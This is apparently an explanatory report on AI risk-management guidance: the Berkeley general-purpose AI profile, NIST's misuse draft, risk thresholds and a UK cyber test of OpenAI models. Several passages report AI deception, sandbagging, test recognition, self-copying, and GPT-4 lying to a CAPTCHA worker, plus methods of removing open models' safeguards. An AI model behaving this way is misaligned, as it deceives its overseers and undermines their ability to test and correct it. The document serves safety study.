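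PEAT itself still operates. The department awarded a new contract for the partnership in September 2025, worth up to $3.6 million over three years, according to HigherGov (2025), a database of federal contracts. On its home page in October 2026, PEAT described itself as funded by the department and promised new tools in the coming months. It used the new federal term "super intelligence" but did not mention the hiring framework. Employers can reasonably use the framework for ideas if they check its legal references themselves.

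There is little evidence of how many organisations use either document, and the sources cited here don't show that any employer changed how it hires. In September 2024, *Letter from Senators Welch and Durbin on the Use of AI* welcomed the human rights profile and urged the State Department to consider how to apply it. Law firms recommended the hiring framework to their clients, and Fisher Phillips thought following it would help an employer defend itself against a discrimination claim. Zero Project's *An AI framework promoting inclusive employer practices for workers with disabilities* (2024) reports that more than 54,000 people used PEAT's AI resources between 2023 and mid-2024, but that was before the framework came out.

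### The administration's reasons and its critics

Both documents grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked as a burden on the AI industry. The State Department has given no separate public reason for leaving the human rights profile in the archive. Its clearest explanation of its new approach to human rights concerns its annual reports on conditions in each country rather than the profile. According to *State Dept defends human rights abuse report changes* (Wallace, 2025), the department says it restructured those reports to remove redundancy, make them easier to read and return the focus to human rights abuses, and that the new process eliminates political bias.

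Critics think the changes introduced political bias. Opinio Juris' *The Trump Administration's Subversion of the State Department's Human Rights Reporting* (2025) calls the new reports "little more than propaganda pieces" and argues that the department now manipulates them to suit other foreign policy aims. It says this hurts asylum seekers who need the reports as evidence, and activists who took risks to supply information. Freedom House, which also criticises the changes, notes that Congress has used the reports in decisions on foreign aid. Shorter reports could be an improvement, but the argument for shortening them doesn't apply to the AI profile, which is already brief and makes no judgements about foreign governments.

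The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, removed its guidance on AI in January 2025. The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that it was still missing in March 2026 and attributes the removal to the wider reversal of Biden-era policy. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, has listed other priorities, including fighting discrimination that results from diversity programmes. The administration can argue that employers needed fewer federal documents about AI, especially since several repeated the same advice.

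But the documents were voluntary, so withdrawing or neglecting them does not free employers from any legal duty. The Americans with Disabilities Act still applies to the interview tool, and some states have added their own rules. Illinois prohibits AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, while the Texas AI law prohibits discrimination only when it is intentional. Colorado's law, as it stood in March 2026, offers a defence to businesses that follow the AI RMF. An employer with applicants in all three states therefore has more laws to follow than in 2024 and less federal help understanding them.

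## The Berkeley profile for general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a model that people can adapt to many different tasks. The Berkeley profile is for the companies that develop these models. The profile goes well beyond NIST's wording on misuse, catastrophic harm and the division of work between companies, but its advice is voluntary.

### Why these models strain the framework

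Much of the AI RMF depends on knowing what a system is for. The water utility in the earlier example could describe its pump monitor's purpose, users and worst failure in a page. The developer of a general-purpose model may sell access to a bank, a games studio and a hospital supplier without learning about most of the products those customers build. It can't set an acceptable error rate in advance, because an error that is harmless in a game could kill a patient.

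One fault can also reach many products at once. Suppose 200 products each have a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. If they run on separate models and fail independently, about two fail on a typical day, and more than ten fail on the same day less than once in 100,000 days. If they all run on the same model and fail only when it does, the average is still two failures a day, but all 200 fail together on an average of one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. Each product's own risk assessment would look the same in both cases, so only someone who looks across all the products can see that they could all fail together.

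Developers also find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do. The Berkeley profile notes that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly might have been visible earlier with a different metric, and gives this as a reason to look for early signs in smaller models. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 70% of the time will finish the whole task only about 3% of the time, but at 95% per step it will finish about 60% of the time. The jump will surprise a tester who counts only finished tasks, but scoring each step can reveal the improvement earlier.

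### Versions, audience and status

The profile comes from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Its eight authors include Anthony Barrett and Jessica Newman of the center and Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety. They published version 1.0 in 2023. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 100 people from industry, government, universities and civil society gave feedback.

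Version 1.1 followed in January 2025. It has more on models that manipulate people, models that can tell when they are in a test, and "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly in a test of dangerous abilities. It also includes actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* calls version 1.1 the first annual update, but no later version had surfaced by early December 2026. (The group has since written a separate profile for AI agents.)

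The profile is nearly two years old, and its examples of leading models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from August 2024. Barrett and colleagues tell readers to replace any obsolete guidance with a current equivalent. That is easy enough for the lists of tests and tools, which have gone out of date faster than the general advice.

The profile is mainly for developers of the largest models, including those working on open models, research projects and models that a company uses only internally. It covers internal models because staff with access to a powerful model could misuse it too. A company that builds an application on somebody else's model needs only parts of the profile, and generally not the expensive ones. The profile does not cover small single-purpose systems like the pump monitor.

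The profile has no official standing. Barrett and colleagues describe it as part of "soft law", meaning norms that companies have some incentive to follow and that regulators can draw on. They did not think soft law was enough, and in 2023 they called for mandatory standards for developers of these models, enforced by regulators with the power to do so.

### The nine high-priority steps

Barrett and colleagues mark nine steps as the minimum. Their list begins with deciding whether to proceed, which depends on the other eight, so the table puts the steps in roughly the order a developer would reach them.

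| Step | AI RMF outcome | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Divide the work | Govern 2.1 | Takes on the tasks for which it has the information and ability |
| 2. Set limits | Map 1.5 | Decides which risks are unacceptable |
| 3. Foresee uses | Map 1.1 | Lists likely uses and misuses, and their effects on people |
| 4. Look for severe harm | Map 5.1 | Checks for factors that could lead to a catastrophe |
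| 5. Attack the model | Measure 1.1 | Has testers search for dangerous abilities and weaknesses |
| 6. Track the rest | Measure 1.1, Measure 3.2 | Keeps a record of important risks that nobody can measure yet |
| 7. Decide | Manage 1.1 | Uses the results to decide whether to proceed |
| 8. Reduce the risk | Manage 1.3, Manage 2.3, Manage 2.4 | Adds safeguards, from training through to release |
| 9. Tell others | Govern 4.2 | Reports the risks to customers, regulators and the public |

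In practice the steps overlap. A developer has to decide several times whether to proceed, and some of the safeguards in step 8 apply while the model is still in training. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. Developers can publish most of this in a model card or similar document. They may withhold details such as security weaknesses, but preferably share them with auditors.

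Two of these subcategories show how much the profile can add to NIST's text:

| Outcome | NIST's wording, in brief | What Barrett and colleagues add |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | The organisation understands and documents the system's intended purposes, beneficial uses, users and settings | List foreseeable misuses even if the model has no specific purpose, such as producing disinformation or helping somebody make a weapon. Ask how the model could affect particular rights, including privacy and equal protection |
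| Manage 1.3 | The organisation plans and documents its responses to high-priority risks, which can include reducing, transferring, avoiding or accepting them | Increase training compute by no more than about three times before testing again. Consider trusted data instead of unfiltered web pages. Limit the model's access to what it needs. Tell users which uses are forbidden |

The limit on training compute, the computing power used to train a model, is one of the few numbers in the profile. A developer planning a model with 30 times the compute of its last one would stop to test at three, nine and 27 times, giving it three chances to notice a dangerous ability while that ability is still weak. But a model can also improve through better prompts, new tools or further training on a small amount of data, so a developer that tested only after increases in compute would miss some improvements.

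Other entries add much less. For Map 1.4, on the business value of a system, Barrett and colleagues offer no guidance beyond NIST's Playbook. Many others consist largely of extracts from the Playbook and the Generative AI Profile, though choosing the most useful extracts saves developers some reading.

### Dividing responsibility along the value chain

Under NIST's Govern 2.1, an organisation should document its internal roles and make them clear to staff. Barrett and colleagues extend this to the whole value chain, from the developer of a model to the companies that build products on it. They say an organisation should take on a risk management task if it has enough information and ability to do something useful, or substantially more than the others in the chain.

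Suppose a company builds an assistant for pharmacies on a developer's model. Patients use it to ask about their medicines. The work might divide like this:

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check the original training data for bias | The developer | It has the data |
| Test whether the model can help to make chemical weapons | The developer | It can test the model before anybody else has access |
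| Test answers about children's doses | The pharmacy company | It knows what patients ask and who will read the answers |
| Test the model again after training it further on pharmacy records | The pharmacy company | It chose the new data, which may have given the model new abilities |
| Report that the model confuses two drug names | The pharmacy company, to the developer | Other products may have the same fault |

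The rule also applies to an organisation that has the *opportunity* to develop the ability, so a wealthy developer can't avoid a test for chemical weapons by not hiring a chemist. Under the same rule, once the pharmacy company changes roles by training the model further, it should consider the advice for developers as well.

However, the rule does not always single out one company. Both may be able to test whether the assistant invents drug interactions, so they still need to agree in a contract who does what. The rule also depends on the companies sharing information, so Barrett and colleagues want developers to tell customers about incidents, near misses and the limits of a model's knowledge.

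The Berkeley profile suggests "three lines of defence" within a developer. The research team manages risk in its own work, a separate risk team checks that work, and internal auditors check both teams. The head of research reports to the chief executive, while the risk team and the auditors report to the board. A risk manager who finds a problem can therefore take it to the board instead of the executive who wants to launch the model.

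### Factors for severe or catastrophic harm

Under Map 5.1, an outcome in NIST's framework, an organisation documents how likely each impact is and how large it would be. Barrett and colleagues stress magnitude, especially where harm would be catastrophic or irreversible, because they worry that developers will concentrate on likelihood.

The Berkeley profile suggests quantifying risks where possible, for example by estimating deaths. Suppose one accident has a 10% chance each year of killing five people, and another has a 0.01% chance of killing 100,000. Ranking by likelihood puts the smaller accident first, even though the larger one has 20 times the expected deaths, ten a year against 0.5. But nobody has good data on an event that has never happened. If the true chance of the larger accident is one in a million, its expected deaths fall to 0.1 a year, and the smaller accident ranks first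 on both measures.

Because such estimates are so uncertain, Barrett and colleagues also give developers a list of warning signs. Some come from how widely people use a model:

- It could treat the same group of people unfairly in many products at once.
- It could fail in the same way across several critical services.
- It could damage public trust or elections through large amounts of false material.
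- It could displace workers faster than new jobs appear.

Others come from what the model can do:

- It can help people make weapons or attack computers.
- It can manipulate or deceive people.
- It can improve its own code, and so become more capable quickly.
- It can tell whether it is in a test or in real use.
- It pursues goals with little supervision, and its developers may have specified those goals badly.

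The profile's example of deception comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and got a human worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. Testers had given it the goals of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, but had not told it to lie.

Barrett and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to be deceptive in certain circumstances. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This suggests that developers should not count on being able to train away such a problem if they find it late.

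A model with more of these factors is more dangerous, particularly if the factors could make one another worse. For instance, a model that can deceive people and recognise tests could look safe in every test. Barrett and colleagues don't combine the factors into a score, so two careful teams could rate the same model differently. They say they may add a score in a future version.

### Red-teaming, and risks that nobody can measure

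Under Measure 1.1, Barrett and colleagues recommend red-teaming to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses in general-purpose models. In red-teaming, testers act like attackers and try to make a model do something harmful. For the most capable models, the subjects to test include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, and whether a model can copy itself to other computers.

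Barrett and colleagues advise developers to run red-team tests on early versions of a model, before training it to refuse harmful requests, and again on the final version. The early tests show what the model can do if somebody gets around its refusals. The later ones can catch problems that the extra training introduced. The profile also recommends bringing in independent testers and giving them enough time, and cites Anthropic's estimate that experts need more than 100 hours with a model to understand its abilities in one field.

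A short test can be worse than none if it gives false confidence, because a failed attack proves very little. If an attack works 1% of the time, a red team that tries it 100 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing it succeed. An attacker who tries it 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed.

Nobody has good measurements for some of the worst risks. Measure 3.2 covers tracking risks that are hard to assess, and Barrett and colleagues insist that developers should not drop a risk just because they can't measure it. They suggest keeping a risk register, a list of known risks that the organisation reviews regularly.

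An entry might cover the risk that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The developer can't calculate the chance of this, but it can assign someone to watch for signs, such as passages in the model's written reasoning about who is testing it. It can also decide what would prompt a new assessment. Barrett and colleagues suggest events such as a safeguard that stops working, a near miss in a critical system, or an ability that arrives years earlier than expected. They also want developers to watch how customers use the model after release and to read online forums, since users often discover abilities that the testers missed.

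### Deciding whether to proceed

Under NIST's Manage 1.1, an organisation determines whether a system achieves its intended purposes and whether to go ahead with it. For a general-purpose model, achieving those purposes is little reassurance of safety, because the same abilities that make a model excellent at writing software, as its developer hoped, can also make it excellent at breaking into computers.

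Barrett and colleagues therefore want developers to consider other likely uses before proceeding. Developers should also check the model against their limits on unacceptable risk and the factors for catastrophic harm, and ask whether its training goals could encourage bad behaviour. For example, a model meant to inform users might learn to keep them scrolling.

Barrett and colleagues want developers to decide whether to proceed before each major stage or investment, including the next large training run, as well as before release. A model can do harm before release if someone steals it or an employee misuses it. It is also easier to cancel a training run than to shelve a finished model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

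This is probably the most useful step in the profile, because it connects the paperwork to a decision. A risk register doesn't protect anybody if the company releases the model on schedule regardless of the risks listed. The step's weakness is that the company that hopes to profit from the model also decides whether to proceed. Independent auditors and a separate risk team can object, but Barrett and colleagues do not give anyone outside the company a veto. A developer with lenient risk limits could complete all nine steps and still release a dangerous model.

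### NIST's draft on deliberate misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), usually called AI 800-1, came out in the same month as version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile. The institute was a unit of NIST and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI 800-1 is meant for mostly the same developers as the profile, but it covers only the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to harm public safety or national security.

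| | Berkeley profile | AI 800-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Misuse, accidents, bias, loss of control and others | Deliberate misuse, such as weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children |
| Structure | AI RMF subcategories | Seven objectives of its own |
| How to judge a risk | By the likelihood and size of the harm | By the extra risk compared with tools that people already have |
| Advice for others | Companies that build on a model | Eight groups, including cloud providers, app stores and the public |
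| Status | Version 1.1, January 2025 | Second public draft, January 2025 |

The seven objectives of AI 800-1 are to identify misuse risks, plan for them, protect the model from theft, measure the risks, reduce them before release, respond to misuse, and disclose what the organisation has done. NIST recommends using these objectives alongside the AI RMF. AI 800-1 isn't a profile of the framework, because it doesn't select or interpret the framework's outcomes.

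The institute treats misuse more methodically than Barrett and colleagues do. It advises developers to write "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile identifies a possible attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting the materials for a weapon, a 20% chance of designing it, a 10% chance of making it and a 50% chance of using it successfully. The overall chance of success is one in 2,000. If a model raises the chance of a successful design to 40%, the overall chance doubles to one in 1,000. Even then, controls on materials could prevent more attacks than changes to the model. The developer also has to consider whether the model would lead more people to try.

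The institute also says that if real attackers would have more time or expertise than the red team, the developer should compensate by making the red team's task easier, for example by giving it more access to the model.

The Berkeley profile is broader than AI 800-1, which covers only misuse. If the model in the pharmacy assistant confuses two drug names, AI 800-1 doesn't apply, because nobody is misusing the model. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, points out that AI 800-1 also doesn't help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination, though the group accepts that one document can't cover every risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as common concerns among major developers. AI 800-1 has appendices on the first two, while the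 third is closer to the Berkeley profile's warning about models that improve their own code.

AI 800-1 may never become final. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the wider advice for other companies in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) but wanted NIST to add risk thresholds. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), in an update from March 2026, describes the work as still active in August 2025. No final version had appeared by early December 2026. The revocation of Order 14110 removed one legal basis for the draft, but the 2020 Act provides another.

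### A developer that wants to release its weights

The profile is hardest to apply when developers publish a model's weights, because they can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

Under Manage 2.4, Barrett and colleagues recommend a staged release for any model at or near the frontier of AI capability. The developer first lets people use the model on the developer's own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. It publishes the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period, further tests go well, and it is confident enough that it can manage the risks. The most capable models should get the longest and deepest testing, since their dangerous abilities may take time to discover.

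OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, partly to limit misuse. Meta gave full access to its OPT-175B model only to researchers, for non-commercial work. xAI offered Grok-1 as a closed product before publishing its weights. Barrett and colleagues count this as a staged release, but the delay was useful only if xAI learned something during it, and they don't know what safety tests xAI ran in that time.

Even a careful online trial can understate the risk of publishing a model's weights, because it tests the model with its safeguards in place, and attackers can remove them from a downloaded copy. Suppose a developer offers its model online for six months, and it refuses 98% of requests for help with malicious software. The developer sees little misuse in its logs and publishes the weights. Somebody then spends a day training a copy to comply, and the copy refuses only 5% of such requests.

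In their advice on red-teaming, Barrett and colleagues say that before an open release, testers should train the model further themselves to see whether its safeguards still work afterwards. If a day's work removes them, the developer should judge the model as if it had no safeguards.

This test is important because other safeguards are lost when a model's weights are released. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* describes it, divides safeguards into those in training, those in deployment, monitoring after deployment, and society's resilience. Once the weights are public, users may be able to undo the safety training, and the developer no longer controls deployment or monitoring. The remaining safeguard is resilience, such as software patches and controls on dangerous materials, which depends mostly on people other than the developer.

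The case for open models is also strong, because more people can use and examine them, and a hospital can run one on its own computers without worrying that the supplier will suddenly change it. Barrett and colleagues accept that openness has great value, but think developers can provide many of the benefits by giving researchers controlled access or by releasing smaller models. This is only partly convincing, because a developer can withdraw access from a researcher who embarrasses it, and a smaller model may lack the fault the researcher wants to study.

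Advocates of open models can also appeal to marginal risk, the extra danger that a release adds to what people can already do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute measures misuse risk this way in AI 800-1. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, says that NIST adopted many of its comments on the first draft of that document. Attackers can already download capable models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST evaluated in April 2026. If a new model is no better at dangerous tasks than one already available, keeping its weights private will stop very few attackers.

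Assessing only marginal risk can miss small increases that accumulate across releases. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of success with the best open model, and each new release adds two percentage points. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, but after ten releases the chance is 30%. Developers should therefore also compare each model with a fixed starting point, such as what an attacker could do without any AI.

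Barrett and colleagues recommend staged release only for models at or near the frontier, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. They also suggest that a developer planning an open release can compare its model with other open models when deciding whether it is near the frontier. A developer has little reason to delay releasing a model that is well behind those anybody can already download. If the model is more capable than all of them, waiting a few months does little harm compared with an irreversible mistake.

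## Thresholds for unacceptable risk

A threshold for unacceptable risk is a limit that a developer or regulator sets in advance. If a model's risk exceeds it, development or release should stop until the risk is reduced. NIST says in the AI RMF that where an AI system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". The framework sets no limit itself, and under Map 1.5 each organisation determines its own risk tolerance.

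These two provisions are in tension. The instruction to stop is based on the idea that some risks are too high for any developer, but a developer that chooses its own tolerance also chooses when the instruction applies, and will never have to stop if its tolerance is high enough.

NIST counts catastrophic risks as unacceptable but doesn't say how probable a catastrophe must be for the risk to count. This could be read strictly enough to stop every powerful model, since none has a zero chance of contributing to a catastrophe, or loosely enough to stop none.

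The people harmed by an AI model often have no say in how much risk its developer tolerates. If criminals use a general-purpose model to attack a hospital, for example, the patients suffer.

### What the Berkeley group adds to Map 1.5

Barrett and colleagues make setting thresholds under Map 1.5 one of the nine minimum steps in the Berkeley profile, and quote NIST's instruction to stop as their example. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) is much more detailed. Its five authors also co-wrote the profile.

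They want people outside the company, including experts in fields such as national security and human rights, to help set the thresholds. A threshold can be a number or a description, but it should be specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed it. It should also be set some way below the level that would be intolerable, to leave a margin of safety.

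At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies had already made a similar promise to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

Four terms are easy to confuse here:

| Term | Meaning | Example for a model that can write malicious software |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The amount of risk an organisation is prepared to bear in pursuit of its aims | The developer accepts some petty fraud, but no serious danger to the power supply |
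| Risk threshold | A stated combination of likelihood and harm that requires action | The chance of a major blackout must stay below 1% a year |
| Capability threshold | A level of model ability that requires extra safeguards or a halt | The model can break into a well-defended network without help |
| Prohibited use | Something nobody may do with the system, whatever its measured risk | No customer may connect the model to the controls of a power grid |

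A model crosses a capability threshold only if it becomes more capable, perhaps through new tools, but it can cross a risk threshold without changing, for example if defenders become careless or more criminals start using it. Prohibitions, such as those listed in the EU's AI Act, restrict what people do with a model. Raman and colleagues suggest prohibiting some uses in fields such as healthcare and lending when the risk estimates are very uncertain, without waiting for the risk to become critical.

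### Testing a model against a yearly limit

Suppose a regulator is worried about a cyberattack that cuts off electricity to a million people for at least a day. It sets a limit of 1% on the chance of this happening in any year, and a developer has to show that its new model won't push the chance above that. (All the figures are invented.)

Without the model, eight groups make a serious attempt each year, each with a 0.05% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.4% a year. With the model, the developer expects ten groups to try, each with a 0.07% chance, which raises the yearly chance to about 0.7%. But the developer isn't sure how much the model helps. The chance per attempt could be from 0.05% to 0.12%, which would put the yearly chance between 0.5% and 1.2%.

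Raman and colleagues describe two ways to deal with this uncertainty. The developer can compare either its average estimate or the upper end of its range with the limit. If the range overlaps the limit, they recommend more testing with a larger sample. The regulator could also add a margin of safety by setting a working limit of 0.5%, half the true limit.

| Rule | First estimate: 0.7%, range 0.5% to 1.2% | After more testing: 0.7%, range 0.6% to 0.9% |
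|---|---|---|
| The best estimate must be below 1% | Release | Release |
| The upper end of the range must be below 1% | Wait | Release |
| The best estimate must be below 0.5% | Wait | Wait |

More testing can satisfy the second rule by ruling out the worst figures. It doesn't satisfy the rule with the safety margin, because the margin allows for mistakes that the range leaves out. The testers may have missed a better way of using the model, or somebody may build a tool six months later that makes the model more dangerous. To get down to 0.5%, the developer would have to cut the risk that the model adds by two-thirds, from 0.3 percentage points to 0.1.

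Safeguards might achieve that for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights anybody can download and retrain. Raman and colleagues therefore suggest stricter limits for open models. Where a company would normally set the limit at human expert ability, they suggest setting it perhaps halfway to that level.

The right limit also depends on what the developer has studied. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued for defining thresholds mainly by likelihood and impact. Raman and colleagues report that the three think a threshold should be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period. If the regulator would accept a 1% chance a year for five kinds of disaster combined, and the developer has studied only blackouts, the limit for blackouts should be nearer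 0.2% a year. The period matters because a 1% chance every year adds up to almost 10% over ten years.

### The thresholds proposed in 2025

Raman and colleagues propose thresholds for eight kinds of risk. Their first draft covered only malicious uses of a model's abilities, but they later added slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination.

| Risk | Proposed threshold, in brief |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific papers and manuals for planning or carrying out an attack |
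| Cyberattacks | The model can help to create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or exposes new kinds of target |
| Autonomy | The model can copy itself or escape to other computers, do open-ended research that contributes to critical steps in improving models, substantially speed up research in AI or other sensitive fields, or help to develop lethal autonomous weapons |
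| Persuasion and manipulation | The model makes fraud or identity theft more effective than existing methods do, or produces misinformation that causes immediate, severe harm |
| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
| Toxic content | The model produces illegal content on request, or its output is strongly linked to large-scale violence or human rights violations |
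| Discrimination | The model's bias exceeds acceptable industry standards and leads to substantially different outcomes between groups |
| Economic disruption | The system can displace so many workers, without adequate measures to support them, that large groups have no means to live |

The thresholds are conservative because reliable estimates of likelihood don't exist. For example, a model that teaches a novice about nerve agents might be tolerable if the novice could never get the ingredients, but it would still exceed the threshold. Crossing a threshold doesn't always require a halt, and may instead call for stronger risk management.

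The thresholds vary a lot in quality. Testers can check before release whether a model is more useful than a search engine for planning an attack, but not whether it will leave large groups of people destitute, because that also depends on governments and employers. The threshold for toxic content is so strict that one illegal answer would cross it. The discrimination threshold relies on industry standards, although Raman and colleagues argue elsewhere that limits can't be left to industry.

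Most of the thresholds also depend on the word "substantial", which Raman and colleagues define only as more than detectable. They want developers to look for small increases in ability without fearing that they will have to stop whenever they find one. That is sensible, but two evaluators could easily disagree about where "substantial" begins. The table is best read as a list of subjects that still need numerical thresholds.

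### The 2026 study of cyber threats

A year later, members of the same group tried to make the cyber thresholds more exact in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). They first compared the thresholds that AI companies had published. They found that many companies used vague terms such as "meaningful" help, and often did not specify whether they meant help for a novice or an expert. Companies also treated each threshold as a yes or no, without probabilities. Six companies that had promised a safety framework had not published one.

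A few companies had used numbers to define risks. Magic, which develops AI for programming, set a threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. Meta's threshold covers software flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. xAI defined a catastrophic event as one causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram of factors that influence one another. Each factor has a set of possible states, with probabilities that depend on the factors feeding into it. The researchers break a threshold into measurable factors, connect them, and estimate the probabilities from tests, incident reports and expert judgement. When new evidence arrives, they enter it and recalculate the other probabilities. They can also work backwards from a breach to find which factors would be most likely to lead to it.

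Their sample threshold covers models that change attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, or that rapidly change the threat landscape. They applied the method to one part of this risk, phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get passwords or money. Their network links factors such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. The network illustrates the method, and they didn't use it to rate any particular AI model.

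A calculation shows what such a network can add. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in messages from a fully automated AI system, against 12% for traditional phishing. Suppose a company's filter stops 90% of 1,000 traditional messages. The other 100 get through and 12 people click. If the filter stops only 80% of 1,000 AI messages, 200 get through and 108 people click, nine times as many. If the company then installs an AI filter that catches 97.25% of them, the detection rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same experiment, about 28 get through and only 15 people click, even though the attacking model is just as capable.

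The method needs a lot of data, and much of it doesn't exist. Security companies' reports may exaggerate threats because fear helps to sell their products. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn a model's test score into a probability, the most important step in setting a numerical threshold. Until someone develops one, a network like theirs is more useful for finding the weakest defence than for deciding whether to release a model.

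### Should somebody outside the company set the limit?

The Berkeley group thinks that companies should not set these limits alone. The argument can be put as five premises:

1. A powerful model can badly hurt people who have no dealings with its developer.
2. The developer gets much of the profit from a release but bears only part of the harm, so its own tolerance will tend to be too high.
3. The people at risk can't easily correct the developer's choice.
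4. How much risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, and technical skill doesn't entitle a company to answer it for everybody.
5. A body that answers to the public can set a better limit and enforce it.

If all five are true, a public body should set the limit.

A developer can't lose more than it is worth, while the damage to everyone else has no such cap. This supports the second premise, though a developer could dispute it by pointing out that a disaster would ruin the company too, which gives it a good reason to be careful. On the third, Jackson and colleagues note that when one group controls a risk and another bears it, public opinion can take a long time to change safety standards. In support of the fourth, they cite a 2025 survey by Schuett and colleagues of thresholds for advanced AI, and they describe defining intolerable risk as a societal challenge rather than a statistical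 one.

The last premise is the weakest. A government may lack people who can test a frontier model, take years to agree on a limit, or want its own companies to beat their competitors. Raman and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk.

A public body could set the limit on harm, since that is a question of values. The developer would then identify which of its model's capabilities could cause harm beyond that limit and present evidence that the model stays within it, and independent testers would check the evidence. Raman and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, with the burden of proof on the developer. California's SB 53 goes part of the way. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law requires frontier developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it leaves the choice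 of thresholds to them, not to a public body.

### Objections to thresholds

Critics can say that nobody knows the probability of an event that has never happened. Raman and colleagues largely agree, and warn that an estimated range may be too wide to apply a threshold to. If the range in the blackout example had been 0.01% to 20%, it would not have shown whether the risk was above or below the 1% limit.

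But a developer that refuses to estimate the risk and releases the model anyway has still judged the risk low enough, without writing down why. Other fields have also had to estimate risk with little data. Jackson and colleagues point to Bayesian networks for ship collisions and for chains of accidents at industrial plants. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike accidents, attacks are planned by people who study the safety rules and look for ways around them. When the range of estimates is too wide to be useful, the developer can use a capability threshold instead.

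Capability is only a proxy for risk, as the two phishing filters show, but testers can measure it before release. A developer can also derive a capability threshold from a risk limit. In the blackout example, ten groups with a 0.1% chance each would reach the 1% limit. The developer can work out what a model would need to do to raise a group's chance to 0.1%, and test for that. The answer will change as defences change, so the developer has to repeat the exercise.

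The objection that companies will move their limits when they reach them is harder to answer. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped that number, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. A company can also move a vague limit without rewriting it, by deciding that the latest improvement isn't "meaningful" or by comparing each new model only with the last one, so every improvement looks small.

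Changing a limit is sometimes justified. If software makers learn to fix flaws within hours, a model that finds flaws becomes less dangerous, and a higher capability threshold may be reasonable. The change should be based on evidence about harm, and the company should make it before testing the model in question. Requiring an outsider's consent would make it much harder to raise a limit just because a product is ready to launch.

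### The Astra models and the UK's hardest cyber test

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results that tested the cyber thresholds. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers attacks by three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

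| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its networks before.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Luck is not a plausible explanation for 12 successes in 12 attempts, though, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of that result.

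The table below applies some of the published thresholds to these results. A "hardened" target is one with strong defences.

| Threshold, in brief | Do the results meet it? |
|---|---|
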